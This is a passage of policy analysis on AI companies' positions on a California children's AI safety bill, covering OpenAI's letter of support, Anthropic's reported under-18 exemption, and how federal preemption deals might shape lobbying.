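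OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill and presented it as building on the company's own work on the merged measure. OpenAI had accepted in law much of what it had opposed a year earlier. The January deal may have made this easier, but so may the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and the near certainty that the bill would pass.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, and Forlini reports that Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. That is a reasonable ground for exemption from a law about children. But a company that only wanted to avoid the cost would ask for the same exemption, so it reveals little about Anthropic's motives.

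A federal bargain that traded preemption for safety duties would be a similar settlement with more parties. Under full preemption, the companies would accept the duties and in return would no longer have to fight in the states. Under the floor preemption in Trahan's November outline, companies would have less reason to accept the bargain, and both camps would still have reason to spend in state capitals.
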